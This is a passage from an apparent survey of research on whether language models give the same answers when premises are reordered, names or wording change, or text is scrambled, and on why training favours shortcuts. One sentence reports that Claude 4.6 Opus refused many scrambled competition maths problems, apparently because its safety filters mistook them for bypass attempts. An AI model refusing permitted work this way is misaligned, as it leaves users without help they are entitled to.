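Every model did best when the rules were in proof order, and PaLM 2-L's accuracy fell by just over 30 percentage points when they were reversed. The effect depended heavily on the number of rules. With only four, GPT-4-turbo scored about 99% in every order. Distracting rules made the effect larger. With 12 relevant rules and five distracting ones, GPT-4-turbo scored 80.5% in proof order but only 49.5% at τ = 0.5.

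The location of the relevant rules in the prompt made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues placed eight relevant rules together before, in the middle of, or after ten distracting ones. Wherever the eight rules were placed, PaLM 2-L scored 67–68% if they were in proof order and 39–40% if they were reversed. The gap between the two orders is therefore not explained by models missing information in the middle of long prompts, as they can.

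The errors suggest that the models tended to use rules in the order listed, and when the next rule did not apply yet, they often made up a fact so that it would. Invented facts spoiled 8.5% of PaLM 2-L's proofs when the rules were in proof order and 30.0% when they were in reverse. GPT-3.5-turbo more often wrongly claimed that there was no proof, on 24.5% of problems in proof order and 55.0% at τ = 0.

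Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences in 220 school maths problems. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. These drops probably overstate the typical effect, because the researchers searched for orders that made a model fail and used those that left the correct answer unchanged.

Some of the rewritten problems are also harder to understand. In one of them, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, spends half of the remaining bills after getting home, triples his money, and changes it all into $5 bills. The problem mentions only at the end that he lost ten bills on the way home. The right answer is 240 bills, but one model subtracted the ten lost bills at the end and got 290. All four models solved the original problem but got this version wrong. A person could easily make the same mistake, since stories usually tell events in the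 order they happened. The maths problems are therefore a less exact test of invariance than the rules about Alice.

Newer models are still sensitive to the order of information. In *The Curse of Verbalization*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) rearranged maths problems so that each piece of information came when it was needed, which consistently improved the performance of state-of-the-art models. They suspect that models learn from human text to process information in the order it appears. To separate this tendency from mathematical knowledge, they wrote problems with nonsense terms and measured how flexibly 12 models could depart from the given order. This flexibility correlated at 0.87 with the models' ranking on LMArena, a public leaderboard. Higher-ranked models thus seem less tied to the order of the text, though general ability may explain both their flexibility and their ranking.

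### Problems with at most three steps

If long proofs were the only cause, order should hardly matter in short ones. Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, using problems with up to 50 premises that need at most three steps of inference. For example, from "Alice is judgmental or Alice is timid" and "Alice is not timid", it follows that Alice is judgmental. Adding the premise "Alice is not judgmental or Alice is sincere" allows a second step, which shows that she is sincere. The model only has to answer whether a given statement follows, so guessing would score 50%.

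The researchers trained eight open models on 100,000 such problems and used three test sets. They generated the first set in the same way as the training data. The other two, called RP and LP, came from different generators. Both put all the plain facts (premises with no "or", such as "Alice is not timid") at the end of the list, and some LP problems repeat a premise. The researchers then moved the facts or copied premises. The table gives the accuracy of one of the eight models, Llama-3.1-8B.

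| Test set | Original order | All premises shuffled | Facts first | Original order plus ten duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same generator as training | 99.1% | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| RP | 99.0% | 94.1% | 89.5% | 93.2% |
| LP | 99.1% | 94.1% | 89.4% | 94.9% |

Ariyani and colleagues say that accuracy can "deteriorate dramatically" after such changes, which overstates the results. The largest drop they mention is 14 points, and the model still answered about nine in ten questions correctly in the worst column. The results do support their narrower claim that the model relied partly on shortcuts, because none of the changes altered the logic of a problem and the model had seen every kind of inference in training.

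Moving the facts to the start lowered accuracy the most. This is easier to explain if the model had learned where facts usually appear than if the problem is memory, because having the fact first helps the reader in the alarm example. The training generator did favour some positions, because it rejected any new premise that contradicted earlier ones. Retraining the model on problems with facts in varied positions reduced the differences between positions but lowered accuracy on the three-step LP problems. Training on duplicated premises also helped, but duplicates still lowered accuracy on LP.

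Reasoning models may avoid most of these errors. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had no special training for the task, scored at least 99.2% at every number of steps on all three original test sets when prompted to reason step by step. Some of its few errors were about vocabulary, for instance treating "podgy" and "overweight" as synonyms when the problem treated them as independent. But the experiments with moved facts and added duplicates tested only the trained Llama model, so o3-mini's high scores do not show that it is invariant to these changes.

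### Right answers and order-dependent states

A model that gives the same answer for every order of the premises might discard the order early on, or it might keep track of the order and still reach the right answer. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Tao, 2026) looked inside 16 open models with one to eight billion weights to see which happens.

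The models had to follow a chain of numerical rules. For example, if F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, then G(F(3)) = −2. Other rules, such as F(5) = 9 and G(9) = 4, formed distracting chains that started from different numbers. Tao used three settings, which had two-step chains with four distracting chains (10 rules), two-step chains with seven (16 rules), and three-step chains with four (15 rules). Each setting had 100 problems, and each problem appeared in the same 50 orders, so every model received 5,000 prompts per setting.

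Tao measured accuracy from one answer per prompt. She then ran each prompt through the model again without generating an answer and recorded the internal numbers at every layer. Averaging these over all the tokens in the prompt gave one list of numbers, hₜₚ, for problem t in order p. The next step was to calculate μₚ, the average over all 100 problems in order p, and μ, the average over all the orders. Her measure, the permutation signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), is

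SNR = (average of ‖μₚ − μ‖² over all orders) / (average of ‖hₜₚ − μₚ‖² over all orders and problems),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The top is large if different orders put the model in different internal states. The bottom is large if different problems do so when the order is the same.

Suppose the state is a single number, and there are two problems, each given in two orders. If the states are 1 and 3 in the first order and 5 and 7 in the second, the averages for the orders are 2 and 6, and the overall average is 4. The numerator is then 4 and the denominator is 1, so the SNR is 4. If both orders gave 1 and 3, the SNR would be 0. Tao averaged the SNR over all layers to get one value for each model in each setting.

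More accurate models tended to have a higher SNR, which is surprising because the order is irrelevant to the answer. Across the 16 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and SNR was 0.86 in the first setting, 0.73 in the second and 0.62 in the third. Larger models could be better at the task and also have a higher SNR for unrelated reasons, so Tao adjusted for size. The correlations fell to 0.82, 0.65 and 0.47, and the last was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.078).

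To see how an order-dependent state can lead to an invariant answer, split the network into two stages. The first stage, h, turns the prompt into internal numbers, and the second, r, turns those numbers into an answer. The answer is invariant if

r(h(g·x)) = r(h(x)),

which does not require h(g·x) = h(x). Someone who looks up a phone number in a shuffled list needs to know where it is on the page, but reads out the same number wherever she finds it. A model may likewise need to keep track of where each rule is in order to find it. The disadvantage is that the second stage has to produce the same answer from a different state for every order, and Tao's 50 orders are a tiny fraction of those possible.

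Tao's results do not establish that keeping track of order helps. They are correlations across models, some of which are closely related, and the SNR may reflect superficial features of the prompt, such as the sequence of function names. An order that puts two G rules before two F rules does so in all 100 problems, and a model's states could encode that pattern without encoding which rules belong together. A high SNR can also come from a small denominator, which means that the model's states differ little between problems.

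The "order-invariant answers" in the title are the correct answers to the task. The study reports average accuracy, not how often a model's answer to the same problem changed with the order, so even the more accurate models may have been inconsistent. The study does suggest that researchers should not infer from an order-dependent internal state that a model's answers also depend on the order, because that can only be determined from the answers themselves.

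### Is it only a matter of difficulty?

People also find some orders harder than others, so one could object that order sensitivity only reflects difficulty. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people preferred premises in an order that let them draw a conclusion from each one immediately. In another study, order affected inferences of the form "if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P", but not "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", which is the only form in the problems about Alice. But that study varied whether a fact came before or after a rule, so we can't infer from it how well people would handle 12 shuffled rules.

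A model that changes its answer when the premises are shuffled isn't invariant to their order, even if the change happens because the new order makes the problem harder. But what would help depends on the cause. More computation might be enough if the model has trouble searching through the rules, while a model that has learned to rely on information appearing in certain places may need different training.

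The clearest way to separate the effect of order from that of difficulty is to change the order without lengthening the search. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini whether two sentences meant the same thing, then swapped the sentences. GPT-4o's F1, a score lowered by both missed paraphrases and false alarms, fell from 0.74 to 0.72, and GPT-4o mini's stayed at 0.67. A change of 0.02 might be partly noise, and an unchanged score can hide changes in individual answers that cancel out. The swap had a larger effect when the models had to say which of two answers to a question people preferred. F1 fell from 0.53 to 0.50 for GPT-4o and from 0.56 to 0.51 for GPT-4o mini. Difficulty is a poor explanation for these drops, since the models had the same two texts to compare in either order.

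Models also differ in which orders they find hard. PaLM 2-L did worst with 12 reversed rules, while GPT-4-turbo did better with them than at τ = 0.5, which is closer to proof order. If some orders were simply harder, every model should find the same ones hard. The two models may search differently, with reversed rules suiting one that works backwards from the conclusion, but then the difficulty depends on the model's method as well as on the problem.

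Es-Sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Structural reasoning — or surface-level sensitivity?*, try to rule out difficulty by using an easy kind of problem. In 2-SAT, each clause offers two alternatives, such as "a is false or b is true", and the question is whether all the clauses can hold at once. A standard algorithm can decide this in time proportional to the length of the list of clauses, so the researchers argue that failure shows "a reasoning gap, not a search gap". But their results show that long lists can still be hard for a language model. On lists that contain a contradiction, the accuracy of the reasoning model QwQ 32B fell from 98.3% with five clauses to 45.0% with 100. Their other criterion is more useful. It says that accuracy should fall only when the structure of the problem becomes harder, and should stay the same when the clauses are merely reordered.

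Their results also show why a test should check the reasoning behind an answer. Llama-3.3 70B correctly said that all the ten-clause lists in one set could be satisfied, but it found values that satisfied them in only 1.7% of cases. It was wrong about every five-clause list that contained a contradiction. It may have been answering "satisfiable" almost regardless of the clauses, and a model that did this would pass a test of invariance to reordering without solving the problems.

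Difficulty probably accounts for much of the drop on 12-rule proofs, since order hardly affected GPT-4-turbo when there were only four rules. It explains the results on three-step problems less well, since putting the facts first did the most harm there and varied training reduced the differences. To measure the two causes separately, researchers would need to test a model on several orders of the same problem that require equally long searches, and repeat identical prompts to see how often its answers change by chance. Chen and colleagues cannot make this comparison because they tested only one order of each problem at each value of τ for a given number of distracting rules.

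## Does a model still solve a problem when its names, symbols or wording change?

Strong models usually still solve a problem after a simple change of names, but changes to the wording or spelling can reduce their accuracy much more. Renaming is a cleaner test than shuffling premises, because the solution keeps the same steps in the same order. But new names can also take up more tokens, look strange, or make the problem less similar to one whose answer the model has memorised, so renaming doesn't keep everything else constant.

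### Bound variables and new names

Logicians call a variable *bound* when a phrase such as "for all x" introduces it. Its name only shows which places in the sentence refer to the same thing. "For all x, P(x)" and "for all y, P(y)" both mean that everything has the property P. Two expressions that differ only in the names of their bound variables are *alpha-equivalent*.

As with program variables, the new name must not already be in use. "For every number x there is a number y greater than x" stays true if y is renamed z. If y is renamed x, the sentence means that some number is greater than itself. A variable is *free* if nothing in the expression introduces it, such as k in "for all x, x + k > x". A free variable refers to something outside the expression, so renaming it only within the expression can change the meaning.

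The inputs of a program function are bound in the same way. A function that takes w and h and returns w × h computes the same thing if it takes a and b and returns a × b, as long as no other part of the program refers to w or h by name. In *EquiBench*, Wei, Cao and colleagues count two programs as equivalent if they produce identical outputs for all possible inputs, as these two versions do.

People's names in a word problem usually work like bound variables too. "Ana has 12 pencils and gives 5 to Ben. How many does she have left?" has the answer 7, and so does the same problem about Mina, Omar and seashells. If Ana starts with 30 pencils, the method is the same but the answer is 25, so the equation f(g·x) = f(x) no longer applies. A model that gets the 30-pencil version wrong may simply be worse at arithmetic with larger numbers.

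*GSM-Identity* (Negi, Puccetti and Esuli, 2026) replaces numbers with less obvious expressions of equal value, as one might write 2³ instead of 8. The answer stays the same, but the solver has to do an extra calculation.

### GSM-Symbolic and its reanalysis

The best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), changed names and numbers together. The researchers turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems, into templates with slots for names and numbers. Filling in each template 50 times gave 5,000 new questions. The 25 models they tested tended to do worse on these than on the 100 originals, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning.

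Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and questioned whether the declines were larger than chance would produce. A model that struggles with one version of a question will probably struggle with the others too, so 50 versions are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. The score on the originals is also based on only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points for a model that gets 80% right.

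They therefore fitted a model of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁V + uₜ,

where p is the probability of a correct answer, V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and uₜ is the difficulty of template t. The number b₁ measures the effect of using a new version after allowing for the difficulty of the template. If b₁ is −0.5, for example, a question that the model originally had an 80% chance of solving has a chance of about 71% in its new form. To find out how uncertain b₁ was, they drew 100 templates at random, with repeats allowed, fitted the equation again, and did this 2,000 times.

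Only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change, even without correcting for testing 20 models at once. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although the 2024 paper had said that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so 5, 20 and 300 would give 0.7 + 1.3 + 2.5 = 4.5. When they included this total in the equation, the effect of the new versions was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

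The remaining declines had no single pattern. For phi-2, the effect disappeared when the model wrote Python code to do the calculation, which suggests that arithmetic was the problem. For gemma-2b, it disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt listed the known quantities under a heading, so this model may have had trouble tracking what each number referred to. These diagnoses are tentative, because an effect can be statistically significant with one prompt and not with another even when its size barely changes.

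The reanalysis does not rule out an effect on the other 12 models, because with only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected. If no model had been affected, about one of the 20 results would be expected to be significant, but eight were. The consistent declines across models give only limited support to the 2024 conclusion, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to have easier numbers, every model would look worse on the new versions.

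Other researchers still report large effects. In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) tested base and reasoning models from several families, including Qwen, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, on problems with the same structure as questions from GSM8K and a harder collection called MATH. Every model's accuracy dropped substantially. Długosz and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 30 billion weights, none newer than those in the original study, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

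Some smaller models probably did get worse on the new questions, partly because of the numbers. This is weaker than a general claim about reasoning. The main comparison also doesn't show the effect of renaming, because no version in it changed only the names.

### Changing only the names

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran a much purer test of renaming. They used all 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam Competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students, and gave each problem four sets of new names. In one problem, a buoy has the volume V = (5/3)πr²h. These are the names that replaced its variables:

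| Kind of name | V | r | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | volume | radius | altitude |
| Unrelated | calendar | monument | daybreak |
| Misleading | surfacearea | perimeterlength | depthvalue |
| Garbled | mnbvcxza | qzxwvtnp | yrklsfhd |

Constants such as π kept their names, and a program rejected any new name that the problem already used. Across 18 models, descriptive names hardly changed accuracy. The other three kinds of name reduced it slightly on average, even misleading ones such as "surfacearea" for a volume.

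The researchers also wrote a fifth version of each problem, with a different setting and answer but the same general plan of proof. Accuracy fell much further on these, including for the strongest models. Hao and colleagues conclude that the main remaining weakness is applying a plan in a new setting, not coping with new names. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the new problems can be harder. In the original buoy problem, the best ratio of height to radius is (2/5)√5. In the new version, finding the ratio means solving the cubic equation

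15t³ − 32t² + 96t − 128 = 0.

Another experiment supports the view that the two kinds of failure differ. When a model failed on a changed problem, the researchers gave it the opening of an expert's solution. This helped considerably when the names had changed, but only to a limited extent when the setting had changed. A model that has mixed up the names "monument" and "daybreak" can apparently recover once it is shown their correct use.

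Replacing a symbol that has a fixed conventional meaning may be harder for models than replacing a variable. In *An in-depth human study of the mathematical reasoning abilities*, Dias-Alexiou, Marrese-Taylor and Matsuo (2025) asked models for short logical proofs and replaced the arrow for "implies" with ♠. The prompt included the axioms, written with the same symbol, so it contained all the rules the proofs needed. With only the relevant axioms in the prompt, Claude 3 Opus produced 87% of the expected steps correctly with the arrow and 72% with ♠. With all 14 axioms, the figures were 67% and 33%. But the study tested only five models, now old, on two theorems and relied on one mathematician's judgement, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

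### The same logic problem as rules or as a story

The 2-SAT study discussed under premise order also varied names and wording. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) used six templates to turn each clause into a sentence. The clause "a is false or b is true" could become "either Ana is on the Blue team or Ben is on the Red team", or a rule about lit rooms, open doors, party guests or people holding a letter. For each setting, they generated ten lists of clauses and wrote each list using all six templates. They tested seven open models, including Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-OSS-120B.

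Average accuracy was similar for all six templates, though, as with shuffled options, a model may still have answered the same list differently in different templates. The order of the clauses mattered more. Shuffling them significantly changed performance on all four types of list and improved it on one. Lists of that type contained pairs of clauses that make two variables equal, and the researchers suspect that seeing the pairs together led models to settle on a wrong structure too early.

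They also tested whether models could exploit a renaming. They took a list of 50 clauses and added a copy with entirely new names. Neither half constrains the other, so a solver that detects the repetition can solve the first half and translate its solution into the new names. These lists were about as hard for the models as lists of 100 different clauses, and the models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the repetition. So a model can do equally well under several sets of names without recognising that two problems are the same apart from their names.

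Accuracy fell by about 25 points when a language model rewrote each clause as a short passage in a detective, spy or heist story. Es-sebbani and colleagues think the extra text made the clauses harder to extract, which would mean the models failed more at reading the problem than at solving it. The stories probably didn't change the logic, since a checking procedure recovered the intended clause from 95.4% of the passages at the first attempt, and a fixed sentence replaced any passage that kept failing.

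### Paraphrased theorems

Paraphrase affects newer models too. *FormInv* (2026) gave nine models differently worded versions of mathematical theorems and asked whether each statement was true or false. On a set of 103 theorems, the models' consistency scores ranged from 54.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 83.5% for DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek V3 scored higher than both reasoning models tested, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, so training a model to reason at length did not by itself produce the most consistent answers.

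When the models received exactly the same prompt again, their answers hardly varied, so randomness alone is a poor explanation for the changes described above. However, this check used only the standard wording of each theorem, and a model's answers might vary more on an unusual wording that makes several answers about equally likely.

Larger models are not always more consistent. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026), the most stable of seven models was the fairly small Qwen3-30B, with 79.6% of its responses unchanged. The test had only 19 problems, too few to rank the models reliably.

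In *InvariantBench*, Wasi, Khan and colleagues tested 15 models on 1,200 problems from 16 kinds of task, with each problem written in four equivalent forms. Changing the form lowered accuracy by 1–5% for strong models and by more than ten points for smaller ones. The rate of "full consistency" was below 5% for most models, above 48% for the best, and above 98% for people.

How bad these rates are depends on what counts as full consistency. If a model must answer all four forms correctly, the rate is a worst-case accuracy, and a model that gets 76% of problems right in each form could score as low as 4%. If the four answers only have to match, a rate below 5% would mean most models change their answer on nearly every problem, which is hard to reconcile with such small drops in accuracy.

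### Scrambled competition problems

More extreme changes widen the performance gaps between models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition for school students. Some kept the text fairly readable, such as putting "not not" before adjectives and numbers or stating that "most" would mean "least". Others reversed the letters in every word, alternated the characters of two problems, or wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explained the rule when a change needed decoding.

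GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped by an average of 3% across the 13 changes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Among the open models, Qwen3-30B dropped by 47% and Nemotron-7B by 53%. Claude 4.6 Opus dropped by 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass them.

All the models coped fairly well with changes to individual words, the changes closest to renaming. Changes that broke words into separate characters produced the worst results, with two open models falling to 0%. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth in rows, but 65% when it ran up and down in columns. The mathematics was identical, so much of this loss must come from decoding the text. People can decode it with pen and paper, but this is extra work, and a model that fails at it may still be able to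 solve the original problem.

### Respelled languages

Renaming can also help separate reasoning from recall. In a linguistics olympiad, contestants see sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, work out the grammar, and translate new sentences. A contestant who already speaks the language doesn't need to work out the grammar, and a language model may have seen a lot of the language in training.

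In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage by respelling the languages in 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. They swapped letters consistently throughout each problem and changed the correct answers to match, so the task is equivariant rather than invariant.

A careless swap would destroy the pattern that contestants need to find. Turkish, for example, has a suffix meaning "without" whose vowel depends on the last vowel of the word. It is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. The vowels in each pair sound alike, and contestants can use this similarity to find the pattern. The researchers could therefore exchange one whole pair for another, but could not split a pair. For each problem, they wrote such rules by hand and produced up to six respelled versions.

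The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems, but none of the 15 scored more than 0.48 on the respelled ones. GPT-5 had the highest score. The drop tended to be larger for widely spoken languages, at least on the harder problems. The average drop across all the models was 0.59 for one Japanese problem and also for one Finnish problem. One would expect this pattern if the models had been using their knowledge of the languages.

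A second experiment removed the information needed to solve the problems. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, but only 2% of the respelled ones. In one case, it translated an English sentence into correct Welsh.

Respelling also makes a problem harder for people, so lost recall doesn't explain all of the drop in model scores. In a trial with 172 participants and six fairly easy problems, those who got a respelled version scored 5.7% lower. On the same problems, the average model score fell from 0.45 to 0.37, but the reasoning models lost only about as much as the people.

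### Tokens, formatting and memorised answers

Unusual names and spellings often split into more tokens than common ones, which could make a renamed problem harder for a reason that has nothing to do with its meaning. Khouja and colleagues tested this by forcing the model Aya-23-35B to process the problems one character at a time. It scored no better, and they take this as evidence against tokenisation as the cause. But their figures leave the question open:

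| Way of splitting the text | Original problems | Respelled problems |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tokens | 0.087 | 0.050 |
| Dash between characters | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| One token per character | 0.053 | 0.035 |

Splitting the original text into characters lowered the score about as much as respelling did. Respelling lowered the score by 0.037 with normal tokens, but by only 0.006 when dashes separated the characters. Tokenisation may therefore explain part of the drop, although scores this low are not strong evidence. A better control would use new names with the same number of tokens as the old ones and about the same frequency in ordinary text. The Putnam results suggest that tokens matter little for strong models, since garbled names hurt performance about as little as ordinary but unrelated words did.

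If a change makes the text hard to read, researchers can ask the model to restore the original wording, then compare its accuracy on the problems it restored correctly with its accuracy on the originals. They also need to count refusals and unfinished answers separately. The 2-SAT study counted unfinished answers as wrong, although Phi-4-reasoning-plus ran out of space in 30.5% of its answers and GPT-OSS-120B in none.

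Memorised answers are a particular problem for tests based on public benchmarks. If a model has seen the original question with its solution, a drop after renaming may show only that the original score was too high. The most direct control is to use problems written after the model was trained, so that the original and renamed versions are equally new to it. Khouja and colleagues did this with five problems from the 2025 UK olympiad that were not yet online, and found a similar drop. Memorised answers can't explain the drop on those five problems, but the model's knowledge of the languages still could.

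An easier control is to leave out the original and compare several renamed versions with one another, since the model is unlikely to have seen any of them. GPT-5 averaged 0.48 on the respelled problems, but its score fell to 0.29 when Khouja and colleagues counted only its worst version of each problem. Some of that gap would appear even if spelling made no difference, because the worst of several attempts can't be above their average. To measure how much, researchers would have to give the model a single version of each problem as many times as there were respelled versions, then take the worst score.

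## Why does training produce spurious solutions instead of invariant ones?

Training examples usually include only a small part of each orbit, so many rules agree on the examples but differ on the rest of the orbit. Which rule the network learns depends on the patterns in the data, the network's design and its starting weights, none of which has to favour an invariant rule.

### Many rules fit the same examples

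Suppose the question about the capital of France appears once in a training set, with its four options in one order. The training loss depends only on the network's answer to that version, not on its answers to the other 23 orderings. There are 4²³, or about 70 trillion, ways to answer those 23 versions, and only one of them gives Paris every time. The loss is the same for all of them, although networks don't choose among them at random, because similar inputs tend to get similar outputs.

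A bias in the data can make a non-invariant rule look better than an invariant one. Suppose a training set has 1,000 four-option questions, and the right option comes first in 900 of them. The rule "pick the first option" scores 90% on this set, but only 25% after the options are randomly shuffled. A network that could answer 80% of the questions from their content and guessed the rest would score 85% both before and after the shuffle. On the original training set, it would score five points lower than the rule, which ignores the questions' content.

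The position rule also reduces the loss quickly. A network with no information gives each of the four options a probability of 1/4, for a loss of −ln(1/4) = 1.39. If it learns to give the first option 0.9 and each of the others 1/30, its average loss falls to 0.43. After the options are shuffled, the same probabilities give an average loss of 2.58, much higher than the 1.39 from equal probabilities.

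Once the network has learned the position rule, training pushes it less towards learning geography. Each training step raises the score of the right option by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that option. At the start, 1 − p is 0.75 on every question. After the network learns the position rule, 1 − p falls to 0.1 on 900 questions and rises to about 0.97 on the other 100, but the network can fit those 100 by memorising them. It would then be right on all 1,000 training questions and still score about 25% on new questions with shuffled options.

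### Counting minus signs

Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, observed networks learning what looks like such a shortcut. In their task, each variable equals plus or minus the one before it in a chain, and the network has to report the value of every variable. For example:

a = +1; d = −c; b = −a; c = b

The obvious method starts from a = 1 and follows the chain, which gives b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1. A quicker method is to count the minus signs, because the last variable in the chain is 1 if their number is even and −1 if it is odd. There are two here, so d = 1. The network can identify d as the last variable because only d appears just once.

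Two kinds of transformer, BERT and ALBERT, started from random weights and trained on 120,000 chains of 12 variables, with the clauses in random order. Accuracy on the last variable rose before accuracy on almost all the others, which is hard to explain if the networks were following the chain. As it rose, accuracy on a variable each network had already learned fell. Later, accuracy on the last variable dropped and then rose again together with the rest, as if the networks had replaced a shortcut with a method that worked on the whole chain.

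Counting always gives the right value for the last variable in these chains, so no test on similar chains could expose it. Zhang and colleagues list four changes that would:

| Change | Chain | Correct value | Value from counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated clause | a = +1; b = −a; b = −a | b = −1 | b = +1 |
| Redundant clause | a = +1; b = a; c = −a; c = −b | c = −1 | c = +1 |
| Two branches | a = +1; b = −a; c = −a | b = c = −1 | b = c = +1 |
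| Separate chains | a = +1; b = +1; c = −a; d = −b | c = d = −1 | c = d = +1 |

The first two changes are rewritings, because the last clause in each is already implied by the others. Counting gives the same answer when the clauses are reordered or the variables renamed, so it has two of the task's invariances. It fails on repetition, which the training data never contained. A test that only shuffled the clauses would not have detected this failure.

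The evidence for counting is indirect, because Zhang and colleagues inferred it from the learning curves and did not test the networks on the altered chains. They did test whether learning the last variable early does harm. They trained some networks to report the first five variables and the last one, and others to report only the first five. The first group had strictly more information but did worse on the variables just after the fifth.

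The shortcut also depended on the starting weights. A BERT model pretrained on ordinary text learned the last variable no earlier than the others. Replacing "=" and "−" with arbitrary tokens made no difference, so this did not depend on knowing what those symbols mean. The pretrained model already had some attention patterns that linked each token to its other copies, and some that linked it to its neighbours. When the researchers trained a randomly initialized network to imitate these two patterns on random tokens and then taught it the task, it also seemed to avoid the shortcut. They suspect that such networks solve the whole chain before the shortcut forms.

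### Counting rules instead of proving

A shortcut can also come from the problems themselves. In the RP and LP logic problems, on which Ariyani and colleagues tested their models, a statement is more likely to follow when there are more rules, because more rules give more chances of a proof. Adding an irrelevant rule doesn't change whether a statement follows, so a network that estimates this from the number of rules lacks an invariance of the task.

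*Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) compares three ways of training on these problems. In RP, the generator picks the rules and facts first and then computes whether the statement follows. In LP, it sets the truth value first and then picks rules and facts to match. The logic is the same, but the statistical patterns differ, so a network that relies on those patterns should do worse on the set it did not train on.

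One system, a BERT classifier, learned only to answer true or false. A second, based on a model called BART, learned to write a whole proof ending in the answer. A third also used BART, but only to write the next step of the proof. A conventional program then applied that step, updated the list of known facts and prompted BART for another. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers.

| System | Trained and tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on RP | Trained and tested on RP | Trained on RP, tested on LP |
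|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false only | 98.6% | 75.0% | 98.5% | 84.7% |
| Whole proof | 93.9% | 80.6% | 84.5% | 75.2% |
| One step at a time, with checker | 99.98% | 99.87% | 99.99% | 99.99% |

The true-or-false network would have looked excellent if tested only on the kind of problem it trained on. But when it trained on RP, its accuracy on LP problems that needed six steps was 50%, the same as guessing. Having a network write out whole proofs did not fix this. After training on LP, where long problems are more often false, that network answered "false" too often on long problems.

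Enström and colleagues also trained the whole-proof network on a version of RP in which the number of rules no longer predicted the answer. This raised its accuracy on LP from 75.2% to 83.2%, and they take the improvement as a sign that the original network had used the number of rules. But the network trained on balanced data also did about four points better on ordinary RP problems, where the shortcut should have helped the original network. Part of the improvement on LP may therefore have a different cause.

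Training on single steps probably helps because the number of rules barely helps predict which rule to apply next. The network has to find a rule whose conditions are among the known facts, which is a step in a real proof. But the stepwise system also differed from the whole-proof one in working forwards from the facts instead of backwards from the statement, and in training on about four million single steps taken from 840,000 problems. The checker's rejection of bad steps can't explain much, because the network almost never suggested a rule that didn't apply. But the checker also kept track of the known facts, which the whole-proof network had to do itself. The study shows that the combination works, but not how much each part contributes.

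### Averaging over examples

Training can favour a non-invariant rule even when the data come from varied sources, because of how it combines them. A training step calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss on each example, then moves the weight according to the average. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo et al.) argues that this average hides whether the same change would lower the loss on all the examples or only some of them.

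Suppose a network is trained on multiple-choice questions from two exam writers. Increasing one weight makes the network rely more on what it has learned about the options, which lowers the loss by 1 unit on each writer's questions. Increasing another weight makes it more likely to choose the first option, which lowers the loss by 3 units on the first writer's questions but raises it by 1 unit on the second's. Both changes lower the average loss by 1 unit, so training increases the two weights equally, although only the first change helps on both writers' questions.

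Over many steps, this can produce one rule for the first writer's questions, another for the second's, and some way of telling the two apart. This combination fits all the training data but fails on questions from a third writer. Parascandolo and colleagues proposed changing a weight only when most of the sources would push it in the same direction. In the example, that would keep the model from learning to prefer the first option.

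This explains some spurious solutions better than others, and it doesn't apply to the 1,000 questions above if the bias is the same throughout. Any two random halves would have the right option first about 90% of the time, so both would favour the position rule, and requiring the halves to agree would not remove it. The method needs sources in which the spurious pattern differs, and someone has to know how to divide the data.

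### Symbols absent from training

In one setting, a network provably cannot learn the right rule from its examples. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2021) describes a learner that sees the "good" words AA, GG, LL and MM and the "bad" words AG, LM, GL and MA. Most people who saw these examples would say that YY is good and YZ is bad. They would have noticed that the two letters of a good word match, a rule that still holds when the letters are consistently renamed.

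Let D be the training data, and let L(D, w) be the rating that a learner gives to the word w after training on D. Let τ be the operation that swaps Y and Z in the second position and leaves all other words alone, so that τ(YY) = YZ. The theorem has two conditions:

1. τ(D) = D. The operation doesn't change the training data.
2. L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w). If someone applies the operation to both the training data and the test word, the rating stays the same.

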